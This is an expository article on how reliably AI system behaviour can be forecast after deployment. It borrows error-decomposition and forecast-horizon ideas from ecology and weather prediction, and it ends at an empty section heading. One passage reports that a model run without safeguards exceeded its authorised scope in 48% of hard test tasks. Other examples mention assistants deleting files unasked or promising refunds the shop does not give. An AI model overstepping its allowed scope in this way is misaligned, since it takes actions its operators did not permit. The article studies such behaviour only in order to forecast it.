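# Conditions under which forecasts of deployed AI behaviour can be reliable

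## What a forecast of a deployed AI system predicts, and how it is scored

A forecast of deployed AI behaviour is a claim about what a particular AI system will do once people are using it. For example, a company about to release a new version of its chatbot may want to know how often that version will invent a source or delete a file without being asked. Unlike the more familiar kind of AI forecast, which predicts the year in which machines will match people at some job, this kind concerns one system, and anyone with access to the records can later compare it with what happened.

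Judging such a forecast takes some care, because people mean quite different things by "the system" and by "what it will do".

### The model and the system around it

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers, laws and technical standards and finds that they often do not distinguish clearly between the two terms. It proposes that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, similarly requires a model to have further parts, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system. The European Commission's help desk for the Act therefore treats AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) as systems, since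 they usually have some form of interface.

A deployed system is a model in real use, together with its instructions, tools, memory, safeguards and users. The instructions are text that an operator places before every conversation, and the safeguards include filters that block certain requests or answers. The legal definitions don't include users, but it is hard to leave them out when forecasting because the system's output depends largely on what people ask.

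The parts of an AI system around the model can greatly affect what the system does. The clearest recent numbers are about capability and come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one turn to the next. At the highest setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which kept only the notes the model chose to write, and 98.6% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations.

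The effect of the effort setting also depended on the harness. In the standard harness, moving from low to maximum effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the other harness, the same model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. Someone who had learned from the first harness that effort matters a great deal would have been wrong about the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large effect of this kind for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates of unwanted behaviour may not vary as widely as game scores, but these results undermine the idea that a model has a single score or rate that holds in every setup.

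Safeguards raise the same problem for behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorised scope 48% of the time in a test using difficult or impossible tasks. That figure is useful for understanding the model under those conditions, but it would poorly predict what customers see, since they use the model with safeguards on and presumably give it many easier tasks.

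A Chinese court distinguished between a model and the system built on it when it convicted the developers of an application named AlienChat of producing obscene material. As Sun and colleagues recount, the court placed the fault with the developers and not with the underlying model, because components of their system had elicited the output. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes the point more generally, describing the model as "a substrate that enables but does not determine" behaviour. A forecast about the model is therefore only part of a forecast about the system, which must also specify the instructions, tools, safeguards and users the system will have.

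### Four targets

The behaviour rate is the share of responses or tasks in which a defined behaviour occurs. A forecast can predict whether this rate will rise or fall, the rate itself, the worst case over many uses, or one particular action. People switch between these targets without noticing, but success at predicting one is weak evidence of success at predicting the others.

If a dental practice stops sending reminder messages, missed appointments will almost certainly become more common, and the receptionist can predict this without checking any records. Predicting whether the share of missed appointments will rise from 6% to 8% or to 14% is harder and requires records, ideally from another practice that made the same change. The worst day of the next five years, when most patients fail to turn up, may depend on a kind of snowstorm that appears in the records once or not at all. Even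 if the practice knows that similar patients keep 19 appointments in 20, it may still be uncertain whether a particular patient will turn up at 9:40 on Tuesday.

This order of difficulty has exceptions. If the share of missed appointments moves only from 6.0% to 6.1%, "about 6%" is an excellent forecast of the rate, but a forecast of the direction of change is close to chance. An individual case can also be easy to predict, such as whether a patient who has not missed an appointment in thirty years will attend the next one.

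Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce two different answers. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) lists this randomness among the conditions that researchers must control when they measure AI behaviour, and notes that models can also respond differently to paraphrases of one question. Both effects make a single action hard to predict, even where the average over thousands of conversations is steady.

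Sample size limits forecasts of worst-case behaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with newer models to forecast the models' behaviour. Their paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, points out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is just under 10%, yet a service that handles 100 million conversations should expect about ten such failures. A forecaster who finds no failures in a million conversations could correctly report that they are very rare and still miss the one the operator most needed to know about.

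### Predicting indicators instead of outputs

The most developed general account of what to forecast comes from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It takes as its object an ecosystem: the problem instances, systems and users present at a given time *t*, together with a record of which of them interact. In symbols,

Eₜ = ⟨Iₜ, Sₜ, Uₜ, Rₜ⟩,

where I stands for the instances (a question, a car journey), S for the systems, U for the users, and R for the relation that links them.

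Within that ecosystem, the forecaster chooses a validity indicator, a measurable outcome such as correctness, safety or response time, and predicts that rather than every output. For a system that writes speeches, for example, the forecaster might predict only whether a speech will contain offensive material. Predicting every output would often be impractical, and for a system that writes speeches or stories it would defeat the purpose, since people want text they could not have foreseen.

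Six imaginary self-driving systems illustrate how much an average leaves out. All six have an average validity of 62.5%. System A's success depends on how winding the road is, and a simple function of that input predicts it well. The same is true of B with fog, while predicting C and D requires both inputs. No simple function of the two inputs captures the pattern of success for E or F. A passenger about to cross a foggy mountain pass can therefore get a useful prediction for A or B and a fairly good one for C or D, but has little beyond the average for E or F.

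The paper turns this into a definition. Take a family of predictors with a fixed budget of data, computing power and parameters. The unpredictability of an ecosystem is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve. In the simplest case, where nothing carries over from one use to the next, the definition reads

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ].

Here p̂ is the predicted distribution of the indicator V for a given instance, system and user, v is its observed value, and S is a scoring rule whose average penalty is lowest when the forecaster states the true probabilities. The minimum runs over the predictors in the family.

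Predictability on this definition is relative to the predictor. E and F may look patternless only because nobody has recorded the feature that governs them (tyre wear, say). The definition also leaves room for chance that no predictor removes. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the forecaster knows it. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), is then

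0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21,

and no forecaster can do better on average. Ecologists have a systematic way of separating this kind of remainder from errors that better data would cure.

A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, so predictability alone does not make a system good. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore looks for a balance between how well a system works and how well someone can foresee where it works. It calls the conditions under which a forecaster can reliably expect good enough results the validity envelope. In one experiment it reports, researchers trained a small separate model to predict when versions of GPT-3, an early language model, would fail at reformatting data. Declining the tasks to which the predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, without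 any improvement to the language models themselves.

The paper also suggests that a predictor for single instances can be used for the other targets, by adding up its predictions to get a rate or searching them for the worst case. Adding them up is fairly safe if the errors are not all in the same direction. Searching them is riskier because it relies on the predictor being right about unusual cases, which it has seen the least.

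### Calibration, baselines and skill

A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she assigns a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Williams and colleagues also apply the term to rates, using "rate calibration" to mean how close the predicted rate is to the rate after release. Calibration is necessary but easy to overrate. A forecaster who gave every journey a 62.5% chance of success would be calibrated, over all journeys, for each of the six self-driving systems, but her forecasts would not help a passenger decide which journeys to avoid.

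A baseline guards against being impressed by too little. It is a simple forecast that a method must beat to be worth using, and for a new version of an existing system the natural choice is "no change": the behaviour will occur as often as it did in the previous version. Skill expresses the comparison as a number:

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one that does worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

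The same forecast can look much better or worse depending on the baseline it is compared with. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment by Burnell and colleagues on predicting whether artificial agents would succeed at navigation tasks. A predictor that used three features of the task and the identity of the agent had a Brier score of 0.154. Always predicting the more common outcome scored 0.453, which gives the predictor a skill of 0.66. Using each agent's own past success rate as the forecast scored 0.176, and against that baseline the predictor's skill falls to 0.125. The second comparison is more useful to a buyer because it shows how much the predictor improves on a simple record of past success.

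Unwanted behaviour in AI systems is often rare, which can make a plain difference between percentages misleading. An error of 3 cases per 100,000 is trivial if the true rate is 500 per 100,000 but serious if it is 6. Multiplicative error instead measures how many times too high or too low the forecast was. Williams and colleagues define it for two rates r₁ and r₂ as the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁, so a forecast of half or double the true rate has an error of 2, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. Since a rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, they add half a case to each count and one to each total before calculating the rates.

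Suppose a shop's assistant sometimes promises refunds that the shop does not give. The previous version did so in 5 conversations per 100,000. The forecast for the new version is 3, and the outcome is 6. The forecast is off by a factor of 2 (6 ÷ 3), while the "no change" baseline is off by a factor of only 1.2 (6 ÷ 5). The formula gives 1 − 2/1.2, or about −0.67, so the forecast has no skill, though its error might have seemed respectable without the baseline for comparison. The forecast also got the direction wrong, because it predicted a decrease and the behaviour became more common.

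A perfect multiplicative error is 1, not 0, so putting these errors straight into the skill formula gives a reliable sign but a distorted scale. Taking logarithms of the errors first corrects the scale, and the skill here becomes about −2.8. Sample size is a more serious concern. If the shop counted its 6 cases in only 100,000 conversations, luck could explain much of the result, because a true rate of 3 per 100,000 would produce 6 or more cases about 8% of the time. If it counted 600 cases in 10 million conversations, luck would not be a plausible explanation.

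### What a reliable forecast needs

A forecaster can expect skill shown on one occasion to recur only if three conditions hold, and must also account for change.

The forecaster must describe the starting state well. This is everything that, when the forecast begins, is true of the system and its surroundings and affects what follows. For the shop's assistant, it includes the model version, the exact wording of the instructions, and what the memory already holds about returning customers.

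A reliable forecast must account for every important cause of the behaviour. An omitted variable is a cause that the forecaster has not measured or has left out of the forecasting model. For example, if a system makes unwarranted promises mostly to angry customers, and nobody records anger, the forecast can look sound until the share of angry customers changes.

The forecast must also be made at a suitable level of aggregation, such as one response, one user, one type of task or all use together. The right level depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. Broad averages reduce the effect of chance, but they can hide a group in which nearly all the problems occur. A forecast for a single response avoids this but may be mostly noise.

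A forecast that correctly describes a system in March may be wrong about the one people are using in June, because both the system and its use can change. Developers update models and rewrite instructions, operators connect new tools, and users learn what the system is good for and start asking for different things.

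## How ecology accounts for forecast error

Ecologists try to predict systems they can only partly measure, such as fish stocks and forests, and several have worked out in some detail where the error comes from. Their work bears on all three conditions for a reliable forecast. They also express the sources of error in a common unit, so a forecaster can see which is largest and decide what to measure next. Whether ecological forecasts have done well in practice is a separate question.

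### Five sources of error

Dietze (2017), in *Prediction in ecology*, derives the error of a forecast from a general description of how a system changes. Suppose an ecologist wants to predict Y, the number of deer in a valley. Next year's number depends on this year's number, Yₜ, and on drivers, Xₜ, such as the harshness of the winter. It also depends on parameters, the numbers in the ecologist's model that fix how strongly Y and X affect the outcome. Because no model is exact, Dietze adds a process error, εₜ, and writes

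Yₜ₊₁ = f(Yₜ, Xₜ | θ̄ + α) + εₜ.

Here f is the ecologist's model of the change from one year to the next. Dietze splits the parameters into an average, θ̄, and a deviation from it, α, for a particular place, year or species. Female deer might raise 0.8 fawns a year on average but 1.1 in one sheltered valley. The process error is the amount by which the population itself departs from the model's prediction, and it would remain even if somebody counted every deer correctly.

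Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how uncertain the forecast is. If f is roughly a straight line over the range that matters, and the sources of error are unrelated to one another, then

Var[Yₜ₊₁] ≈ (∂f/∂Y)² Var[Yₜ] + (∂f/∂X)² Var[X] + (∂f/∂θ)² (Var[θ̄] + Var[α]) + Var[ε].

The five variances on the right are the five sources of error. Var[Yₜ] is the ecologist's uncertainty about how many deer there are now, Var[X] is her uncertainty about the coming winter, and Var[θ̄] is her uncertainty about the average parameters. Var[α] is the real variation between valleys or years, and Var[ε] is the process error.

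A term such as ∂f/∂Y is a sensitivity, the change in the prediction per unit change in that input. Each source of error except process error contributes its uncertainty multiplied by its squared sensitivity, so both are needed to estimate its contribution. For example, an animal whose activity follows the tides responds strongly to that driver but is still easy to predict, because tide tables are accurate.

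A forecast that depends on a driver requires a forecast of the driver too, so the cause that best explains past data may not give the best forecast. Suppose that winter temperature explains deer numbers well, leaving a process variance of 1, but is so hard to predict that it adds a variance of 3. Woodland area explains deer numbers less well, leaving a process variance of 2, but it changes slowly and adds only 0.5. The woodland model gives the better forecast, with a total variance of 2.5 against 4. Dietze points out that the usual statistical criteria for choosing a model ignore uncertainty about future drivers, and therefore tend to favour models that are too complex for prediction.

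### When a precise starting state helps

The first term in the formula differs from the others because this year's uncertainty about Y becomes part of next year's. Whether it grows or fades depends on ∂f/∂Y. Suppose a forecast begins with a variance of 1, process error adds 0.25 at every step, and there are no other sources of error. If each step multiplies a deviation by *a*, the variance V follows

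Vₜ₊₁ = a²Vₜ + 0.25.

| Multiplier *a* | Length of forecast | Variance with an uncertain start | Variance with an exactly known start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 5 steps | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 1 step | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 5 steps | 9.1 | 2.9 |

Except in very short forecasts, a precise starting state helps only where errors grow. If each step multiplies the existing error by 0.5, an exact initial count halves the variance of a one-step forecast but makes no visible difference after five steps. By then the variance has settled near 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.25), or 0.33, whatever its starting value. If the multiplier is 1.2, an exact initial count removes about two-thirds of the variance after five steps. The variance still reaches 2.9, because the process error added at each step grows over the steps that follow.

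The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so weather services spend heavily on satellites, balloons and ground stations to measure its current state. Dietze doubts that most ecological systems resemble it. Some epidemics appear to be chaotic or to pass through unstable periods. But a chaotic population would crash often and run a high risk of dying out, and many populations are known to have feedback that pulls them back towards their usual size. He therefore proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most ecological forecasters cannot ignore the four sources of error other than uncertainty about the starting state.

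### What more data can reduce

More data reliably reduce uncertainty about a model's average parameters. The standard error of an average usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many observations roughly halve it. Parameter uncertainty is the largest source of forecast error when records are short, as with a new disease or a newly arrived species, and when a model has too many parameters for its data. It also acts as a bias, because the same error affects every forecast that uses the parameter. If an ecologist overestimates the average survival of fawns, the estimate will be too high in every valley and every year, so adding up the valleys will not cancel the error.

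Better measurement likewise reduces uncertainty about the starting state. Uncertainty about drivers is harder to reduce because it usually grows with the length of the forecast, although some drivers, such as soil type, hardly change.

Sampling more units, such as valleys in a deer count, gives a better estimate of how much the units differ but does not make them differ less. Ecologists can also learn whether the variation lies mostly between sites or between years. Dietze imagines ten sites observed for ten years, in two cases with the same total variation. If 75% of the variation lies between sites, next year's value at a familiar site is fairly easy to predict. If 75% lies between years, it is easier to predict the value at a new site in a year already observed, because the sites tend to move together. A forecast for a new site in a new year is equally uncertain in both cases.

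Process error includes both flaws in the model and chance events, such as individual births and deaths. Ecologists can explain part of this error by finding a cause and measuring it. Dietze expects process error to fall towards a level above zero, but cannot say in general whether that level will be high or low.

His worked example shows how much each source of error's share can change when forecasts are added up over time. He fitted a simple model to 16 days of measurements from an old forest in Michigan, then predicted the exchange of carbon between the forest and the air for every half-hour of the next 16 days. On average, process error made up 73% of the variance of the half-hourly forecasts, uncertain weather 21%, uncertain parameters 6%, and the starting state 0.3%. When he used the same simulations to forecast the running total of carbon exchanged, process error fell to 4% because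 much of it averaged out. Parameters rose to 57% and weather to 39%.

These results come from one forest and one deliberately simple model, and part of the 73% may be measurement noise that the model treated as real variation. The direction of the change is less doubtful, because random errors cancel in a total while biases accumulate. Forecasters would therefore look for missing causes to improve the half-hourly figures, but would improve the total more by estimating the parameters more precisely.

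If the formula omits a variable, that variable's effects are counted as process error or as variability between units. The estimated size of those effects reflects how widely the variable ranged in the past. If it later moves outside that range, the forecast can be badly wrong while its stated uncertainty stays the same.

For this reason, Evans, Bithell and colleagues (2013) argue in *Predictive systems ecology* that ecologists should not extend statistical descriptions of past data to new conditions. They recommend modelling the underlying mechanisms, such as how individual animals feed and breed, because such models are more likely to hold when conditions change. They also reject the common worry that errors must multiply in a complicated model, since feedbacks can damp them. Pennekamp, Adamson and colleagues (2017) are more cautious in *The practice of prediction*. They reviewed applied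 fields from fisheries to epidemiology and found neither kind of model clearly superior. Mechanistic models need detailed data that are often missing, and their advantage in new conditions depends on including the right mechanisms.

### How far ahead a forecast stays useful

Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, propose the forecast horizon as a single measure of how far a useful forecast can reach. The ecologist first chooses a measure of forecast quality, such as the correlation between predicted and observed values, and then a threshold below which the forecast is no longer useful. The horizon is the point at which average performance drops below that threshold. When a forecast informs a real decision, Petchey and colleagues want the people who will use it to help set the threshold.

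If small errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, the horizon is roughly

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀),

where δ₀ is the error at the start and Δ the largest error the user can accept. The logarithm makes better measurement a slow way to extend the horizon. With errors that grow by a factor of 1.2 per step and no process error, cutting the starting error to a tenth adds about 13 steps. If errors double at each step, the same improvement adds only about three.

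Forecast horizons can be measured in space as well as time. Using data from a survey of North American birds, Petchey and colleagues measured how well counts from one route predicted counts from another. With a threshold correlation of 0.7, the horizon was just over 600 kilometres. They suggest that ecologists could also measure horizons in degrees of warming, for models built on data from today's climate.

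Another of their case studies tests how different uncertainties combine. They used a simple population model in its chaotic range, treated one run as the truth, and forecast it with copies of the model whose settings were slightly wrong. The correlation between the forecasts and the true run fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within 30 generations. The forecast horizon was short whenever the growth rate was very uncertain, and a more precise count of the initial population lengthened it only when the growth rate was known fairly well. Adding random births and deaths to the true run made the horizon very short in every case. Effort spent measuring the starting state can therefore be wasted if another source of error is large.

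A second simulation followed species competing for resources. In some runs the species evolved, but the forecasting model never included evolution. Without evolution, the abundance of one species and the total mass of all species could be predicted about equally far ahead. With evolution, the total was consistently predictable further ahead than the single species, possibly because when one species declines, its competitors take over the resources it leaves, and evolution supplies more competitors able to do so. Petchey and colleagues conclude that evolution can sometimes make a system more predictable. At least in this simulation, a model could omit a process that kept changing the individual species and still forecast their total mass.

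Prediction is sometimes easier for cases further from what the forecaster knows. Petchey and colleagues also tested a model that predicted which introduced plants the native butterflies and moths of Central Europe would eat. Its predictions were more accurate for plants distantly related to an insect's known food plants than for close relatives. Many of these insects eat plants from roughly one family, so ruling out an unrelated plant is easier than identifying which plants within that family they will eat.

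A forecast horizon also depends on what the forecast is compared with. *The ecological forecast horizon revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) defines three horizons. The potential horizon is how long many runs of one model stay close together when they start from slightly different conditions. It is an upper limit because it assumes that the model is perfect. The actual horizon is the time until the forecast's error, measured against observations, exceeds a chosen tolerance. The relative horizon is the time for which the forecast beats a baseline.

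The time a forecast stays within a given error limit can differ greatly from the time it beats a baseline, which is its relative horizon. Wesselkamp and colleagues tested a machine-learning model of soil temperature at 13 French stations. Between 5 and 20 centimetres below the surface, the error at the median station stayed within 1.5 degrees throughout the 14-day test. Yet the model beat the baseline, an older physical model that it imitates, for less than two days. The machine-learning model started from measured temperatures and the physical model did not, so the relative horizon roughly shows how long a good starting state helped. The relative horizon was 12 hours at the surface and four days in the deepest layer, where temperature changes more slowly.

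How far ahead a system can be predicted may also depend on when the forecast begins. In a simulation of two interacting populations, Wesselkamp and colleagues found potential horizons of 25 and 27 generations. The horizon fell below ten when the system was approaching a part of the seasonal cycle in which the populations overshot, although the system was stable overall. A single figure for the horizon may hide such periods.

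### Limits that better models cannot remove

A short forecast horizon may reflect a poor model or a system that no model could predict well. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, use "realised predictability" for what forecasters achieve with the models they have, and "intrinsic predictability" for what the best possible model would achieve. The gap between the two is the room for improvement, so better data and models should help when it is wide. If forecasts are poor even though the gap is narrow, forecasters have to settle for predicting something coarser.

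Chaos is the best-known obstacle, but a perfect description of the starting state would in principle overcome it. Beckage and colleagues are more concerned with computational irreducibility, which means that the only way to learn a system's state at step 1,000 is to work through the 999 steps before it. A system can be irreducible even if it involves no chance. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without working through the days in between.

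A row of cells, each white, grey or black, illustrates the idea. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are only 27 combinations. Yet changing one cell in the first row produces a very different pattern. In one run, the pattern appears to settle after nearly 9,000 steps, and it is unclear how anyone could have predicted this without carrying out the steps.

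Beckage and colleagues think that many ecosystems are irreducible because their species interact in too many ways and nobody can list in advance which features of a new environment will matter to a newcomer. Living things also create niches for other living things, as trees did for the animals that now live in them. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an analogy with simple rule systems, and they do not measure the irreducibility of any real ecosystem. Petchey and colleagues note that little is known about how irreducible real ecosystems are. A long run of failed forecasts would be weak evidence of irreducibility, since a lack of data could produce much the same failures.

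An irreducible system can still be predictable at a broader level. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure obey a simple law. It may be impossible to predict which tree will fill a gap in a forest, even though the mix of species across the whole forest is roughly predictable. Pennekamp and colleagues note that when people break up a forest, it may be easy to predict that some bird species will disappear but much harder to predict which ones.

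A broader forecast gains accuracy by giving up detail. In *More complex complexity*, Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues (2012) expect the same gain in accuracy to require the least loss of detail in physical systems, whose rules stay fixed. They expect it to require a greater loss in living systems, where evolution changes the rules as the system runs, and in human societies, where people also imagine new possibilities and act on them.

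### Applying the scheme to deployed AI systems

These ideas apply to deployed AI systems only by analogy. The parameters in Dietze's formula belong to the forecaster's model, and are not the numbers inside an AI model that training adjusts. A developer can know all of the AI model's numbers exactly and still be unsure how much more often its system promises unwarranted refunds to angry customers than to calm ones.

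| Source of error | In a forecast of deer | Counterpart in a deployed AI system | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How many deer there are now | Model version, instructions, tools, safeguards, contents of memory | Access to the records |
| Drivers | Coming winters | What users ask, what websites and tools return | Better forecasts of use |
| Parameter uncertainty | Average survival of fawns | Average effect of a cause, such as a customer's anger, on the behaviour rate | More data on the same version |
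| Parameter variability | Lasting differences between valleys | Lasting differences between operators, languages or groups of users | Finding out what explains the differences |
| Process error | Chance deaths, flaws in the model | Random choice of words, unrecorded causes | Recording more causes, or forecasting a broader average |

The analogy is weakest where nothing carries over from one use to the next. This year's deer are the parents of next year's, but if a chatbot has no memory, an odd answer to one customer does not affect what the next customer sees. Dietze's equation still applies with the present state left out, and errors cannot grow from one conversation to another. They can grow within a long conversation, or when an agent works on a task for hours, because each output becomes part of the input for what follows. A wrong assumption at the third step might disappear at the fourth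 or affect every later step. Knowing the starting state precisely would matter much more if such errors persist, and forecasters can test whether they do by starting runs from slightly different states and comparing them.

Such tests are much easier with AI systems than with ecosystems. A developer can save a system's state, make a thousand copies and give each the same request. Since the starting state and the request are identical, differences between the answers show the process error. The developer can then vary the instructions or the requests and measure how much variation each adds. Dietze did something similar for the forest, introducing one source of uncertainty at a time, but he had to do it in a computer model because a real forest can't be returned to an earlier state.

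Copying also makes computational irreducibility much less of an obstacle to forecasting. Even if the only way to learn what a system will do is to run every step, a developer can often run those steps in a copy before release. Deployment simulation, in which Williams and colleagues replayed past conversations with newer models, works this way. It requires no theory of why the model behaves as it does, but the copy must meet conditions like those in real use, and the parts of a deployed system that matter most here are the hardest to copy. Users react to what the system tells them, websites change, and resetting an agent does not undo the emails it has sent. If Beckage and colleagues are right that human societies are the hardest systems to predict, much of the difficulty in forecasting a deployed system will come from its users.

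AI forecasters also face a problem with few parallels in ecology, because developers can replace the model behind an existing product all at once. In Dietze's terms, this changes the function f itself as well as the parameters the forecaster has estimated. The new model then resembles a newly arrived species, for which records are short and parameter uncertainty is large. The variance formula does not account for the switch unless the forecaster adds it.

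The comparison with a new species is somewhat too pessimistic. Ecologists may discover an invasion years after it began, but a developer knows when it released a new version and can run the old and new versions on the same requests. If the two behave alike over a wide range of requests, much of the old version's record remains useful. If they differ, the developer learns this before the forecast fails in public. An outside forecaster without access to both versions may not.

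## Which forecasts have worked in weather, ecology, economics and social science

Researchers can list the sources of forecast error from theory, but to measure the size of those errors they need a record of forecasts made before the event and scored after it. Weather services have kept such a record for decades, and their forecasts have steadily improved. Forecasts in ecology, social science and economics have a much less encouraging record, for reasons that differ by field.

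### Weather and the starting state

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that weather forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They credit better models of physical processes, better estimates of the starting state, and ensembles.

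No weather service can measure the whole atmosphere, so each one starts from its own previous forecast and corrects it with new observations. This is called data assimilation. For a single quantity, such as the temperature at one place, the correction is

corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = V₁ ÷ (V₁ + V₂).

V₁ is the variance of the forecast and V₂ the variance of the observation's error. Suppose the forecast is 12 degrees with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with an error variance of 1 reads 10. K is then 0.8 and the corrected value is 10.4. Its variance is 0.8, lower than the forecast's or the thermometer's.

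Repeating the correction matters most where errors grow. In the earlier example, where each step multiplied errors by 1.2, the variance rose from 1 to 9.1 in five steps. If the forecaster corrects the estimate at every step using a measurement with an error variance of 1, the variance settles near 0.49. The method depends on accurate error estimates. Dietze, Fox and colleagues warn in *Iterative near-term ecological forecasting* (2018) that observations with understated errors get too much weight and make the next forecast overconfident.

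Forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere at the start of a forecast, so the weather service runs an ensemble, which means running its model many times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. If it rains on Friday in 35 of 50 runs, the chance of rain is roughly 70%. Forecasters can also use the spread between the runs to judge how hard the week is to predict.

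An ensemble covers only the uncertainties built into it. Belleflamme and colleagues (Ecological Forecasting Initiative conference abstracts, 2026) forecast underground water in central Europe for every spring and summer from 2018 to 2025, using 50 runs per forecast. The forecasts clearly beat an outlook based on past climate. But the runs were too similar to one another, especially in abnormally dry conditions, although the drier runs still included the droughts.

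Better measurement can extend the forecast horizon only so far. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated that cutting the current starting error to a tenth would add at most about five days. This fits the formula for the forecast horizon, in which the horizon grows only logarithmically as the starting error shrinks.

Dietze and colleagues think weather forecasts improved through practice as well as through better instruments and computers. The first computer forecasts were unimpressive, but meteorologists kept issuing them, compared them with the weather that followed, and corrected their models. Dietze and colleagues complain that ecologists tend to insist that a model work well before anyone uses it to forecast.

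### Ecology and the calendar

Ecologists are trying to adopt this routine through iterative near-term forecasting. They forecast between a day and a decade ahead, compare the forecast with new data, update both the model and their estimate of the ecosystem's state, and forecast again. Slow publication is one obstacle. Dietze and colleagues note that frequent measurements from lakes typically take two to five years to appear in print, too late to use in a forecast for the following week.

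The National Ecological Observatory Network (NEON), which monitors sites across the United States, supplies data for an open contest that removes this obstacle. Anyone can forecast NEON's measurements before NEON collects them, and the organisers score the forecasts as the data arrive. In *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts?*, Olsson, Carey and colleagues analysed the results for seven lakes in 2023. Teams used 28 models to forecast surface temperature and dissolved oxygen for each of the next 30 days.

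Each forecast had to state its uncertainty, so the organisers scored the whole range of values it allowed for. Their measure was

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − H(y))² dy,

where F(y) is the stated probability that the temperature will be at most y, and H(y) is 1 if it turned out to be at most y and 0 if it did not. This extends the Brier score by adding up the squared gap over every possible threshold. The result is in degrees, and for a forecast that gives one number without any uncertainty it equals the ordinary error.

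The main baseline was the average for the same date in previous years. Only 10 of 29 temperature models and 6 of 15 oxygen models beat it over the year. The best temperature model improved the score by an average of 0.22 degrees, while the gains for oxygen ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 milligrams per litre.

The results for temperature depended heavily on how far ahead the forecast was. Of the two simple forecasts, assuming no change was better for the first three days, and using the average for the date was better after that. Models built on the physics of lakes generally did best for about ten days. Most of the ten successful models lost their advantage over the date average between 15 and 25 days ahead, and only one, a machine-learning model, kept it for all 30. Olsson and colleagues suspect that the physical models declined because the weather forecasts they used were poor beyond ten days,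 but they have not separated this from other causes.

The weaker models also tended to be overconfident. For nine of the 18 that did worse than the baseline, fewer than 80% of the measurements fell within the forecasts' 80% ranges. Most of the weaker models allowed for uncertainty about the coming weather and little else. Six of the ten successful models allowed for all five kinds of uncertainty that Olsson and colleagues distinguish, including errors in the lake model itself.

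Skill was highest at lakes where 2023 was least like the past. Two lakes in North Dakota were much warmer than in earlier years, particularly in May and June, so the date average predicted poorly there and the models scored well by comparison. High skill can therefore result from a poor baseline, so a forecaster should report the forecast's error as well as its skill.

In another part of the contest, teams predicted how green the trees in eight forests would be each day in spring. *Predicting spring phenology in deciduous broadleaf forests* (Wheeler, Dietze and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of 192,536 predictions from eighteen models, including the two simple baselines. Over the whole period, the historical average for the date had more skill than any team's model. Forecasts were better at short range and worse near the time when buds opened, when they would have been most informative.

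The contest has grown much larger since then. In the abstracts of the Ecological Forecasting Initiative, Thomas and Boettiger count more than 82 million individual forecasts at 81 sites since 2021. But the papers on the contest listed on the Initiative's *Learn more* page report results only for lakes and spring greenness. It is still largely unsettled how predictable the contest's other subjects, such as ticks, are.

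### Conditions with no past analogue

A forecast based on past counts can only repeat the kinds of change those counts contain. One participant in the tick contest used only previous tick numbers. His forecast did reasonably well where numbers were stable, according to NEON, but missed the drastic changes at other sites.

The usual answer is to model the underlying mechanisms, though Lewis, Rollinson and colleagues (2022) point out in *The power of forecasts to advance ecological theory* that purely statistical models often predict the near term better. Frequent updating helps with gradual change because each forecast starts from the current state. It does little for sudden jumps, which the forecaster learns of only after they happen.

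Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger examine such jumps in simulated populations. In one simulation, a grazed population stays near a high level until random shocks push it down to a low one. Infinitely many models fit the data collected before the fall. They all predict the same small movements around the high level but give different chances of a collapse. Lapeyrolerie and Boettiger argue that predicting that chance from the population's own history is essentially impossible without further information. They therefore give the forecaster records from comparable populations that have already collapsed. Even with the correct model, a forecaster could not predict when the next collapse will come, but could calculate how likely it is within a given time.

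### Social science and individual lives

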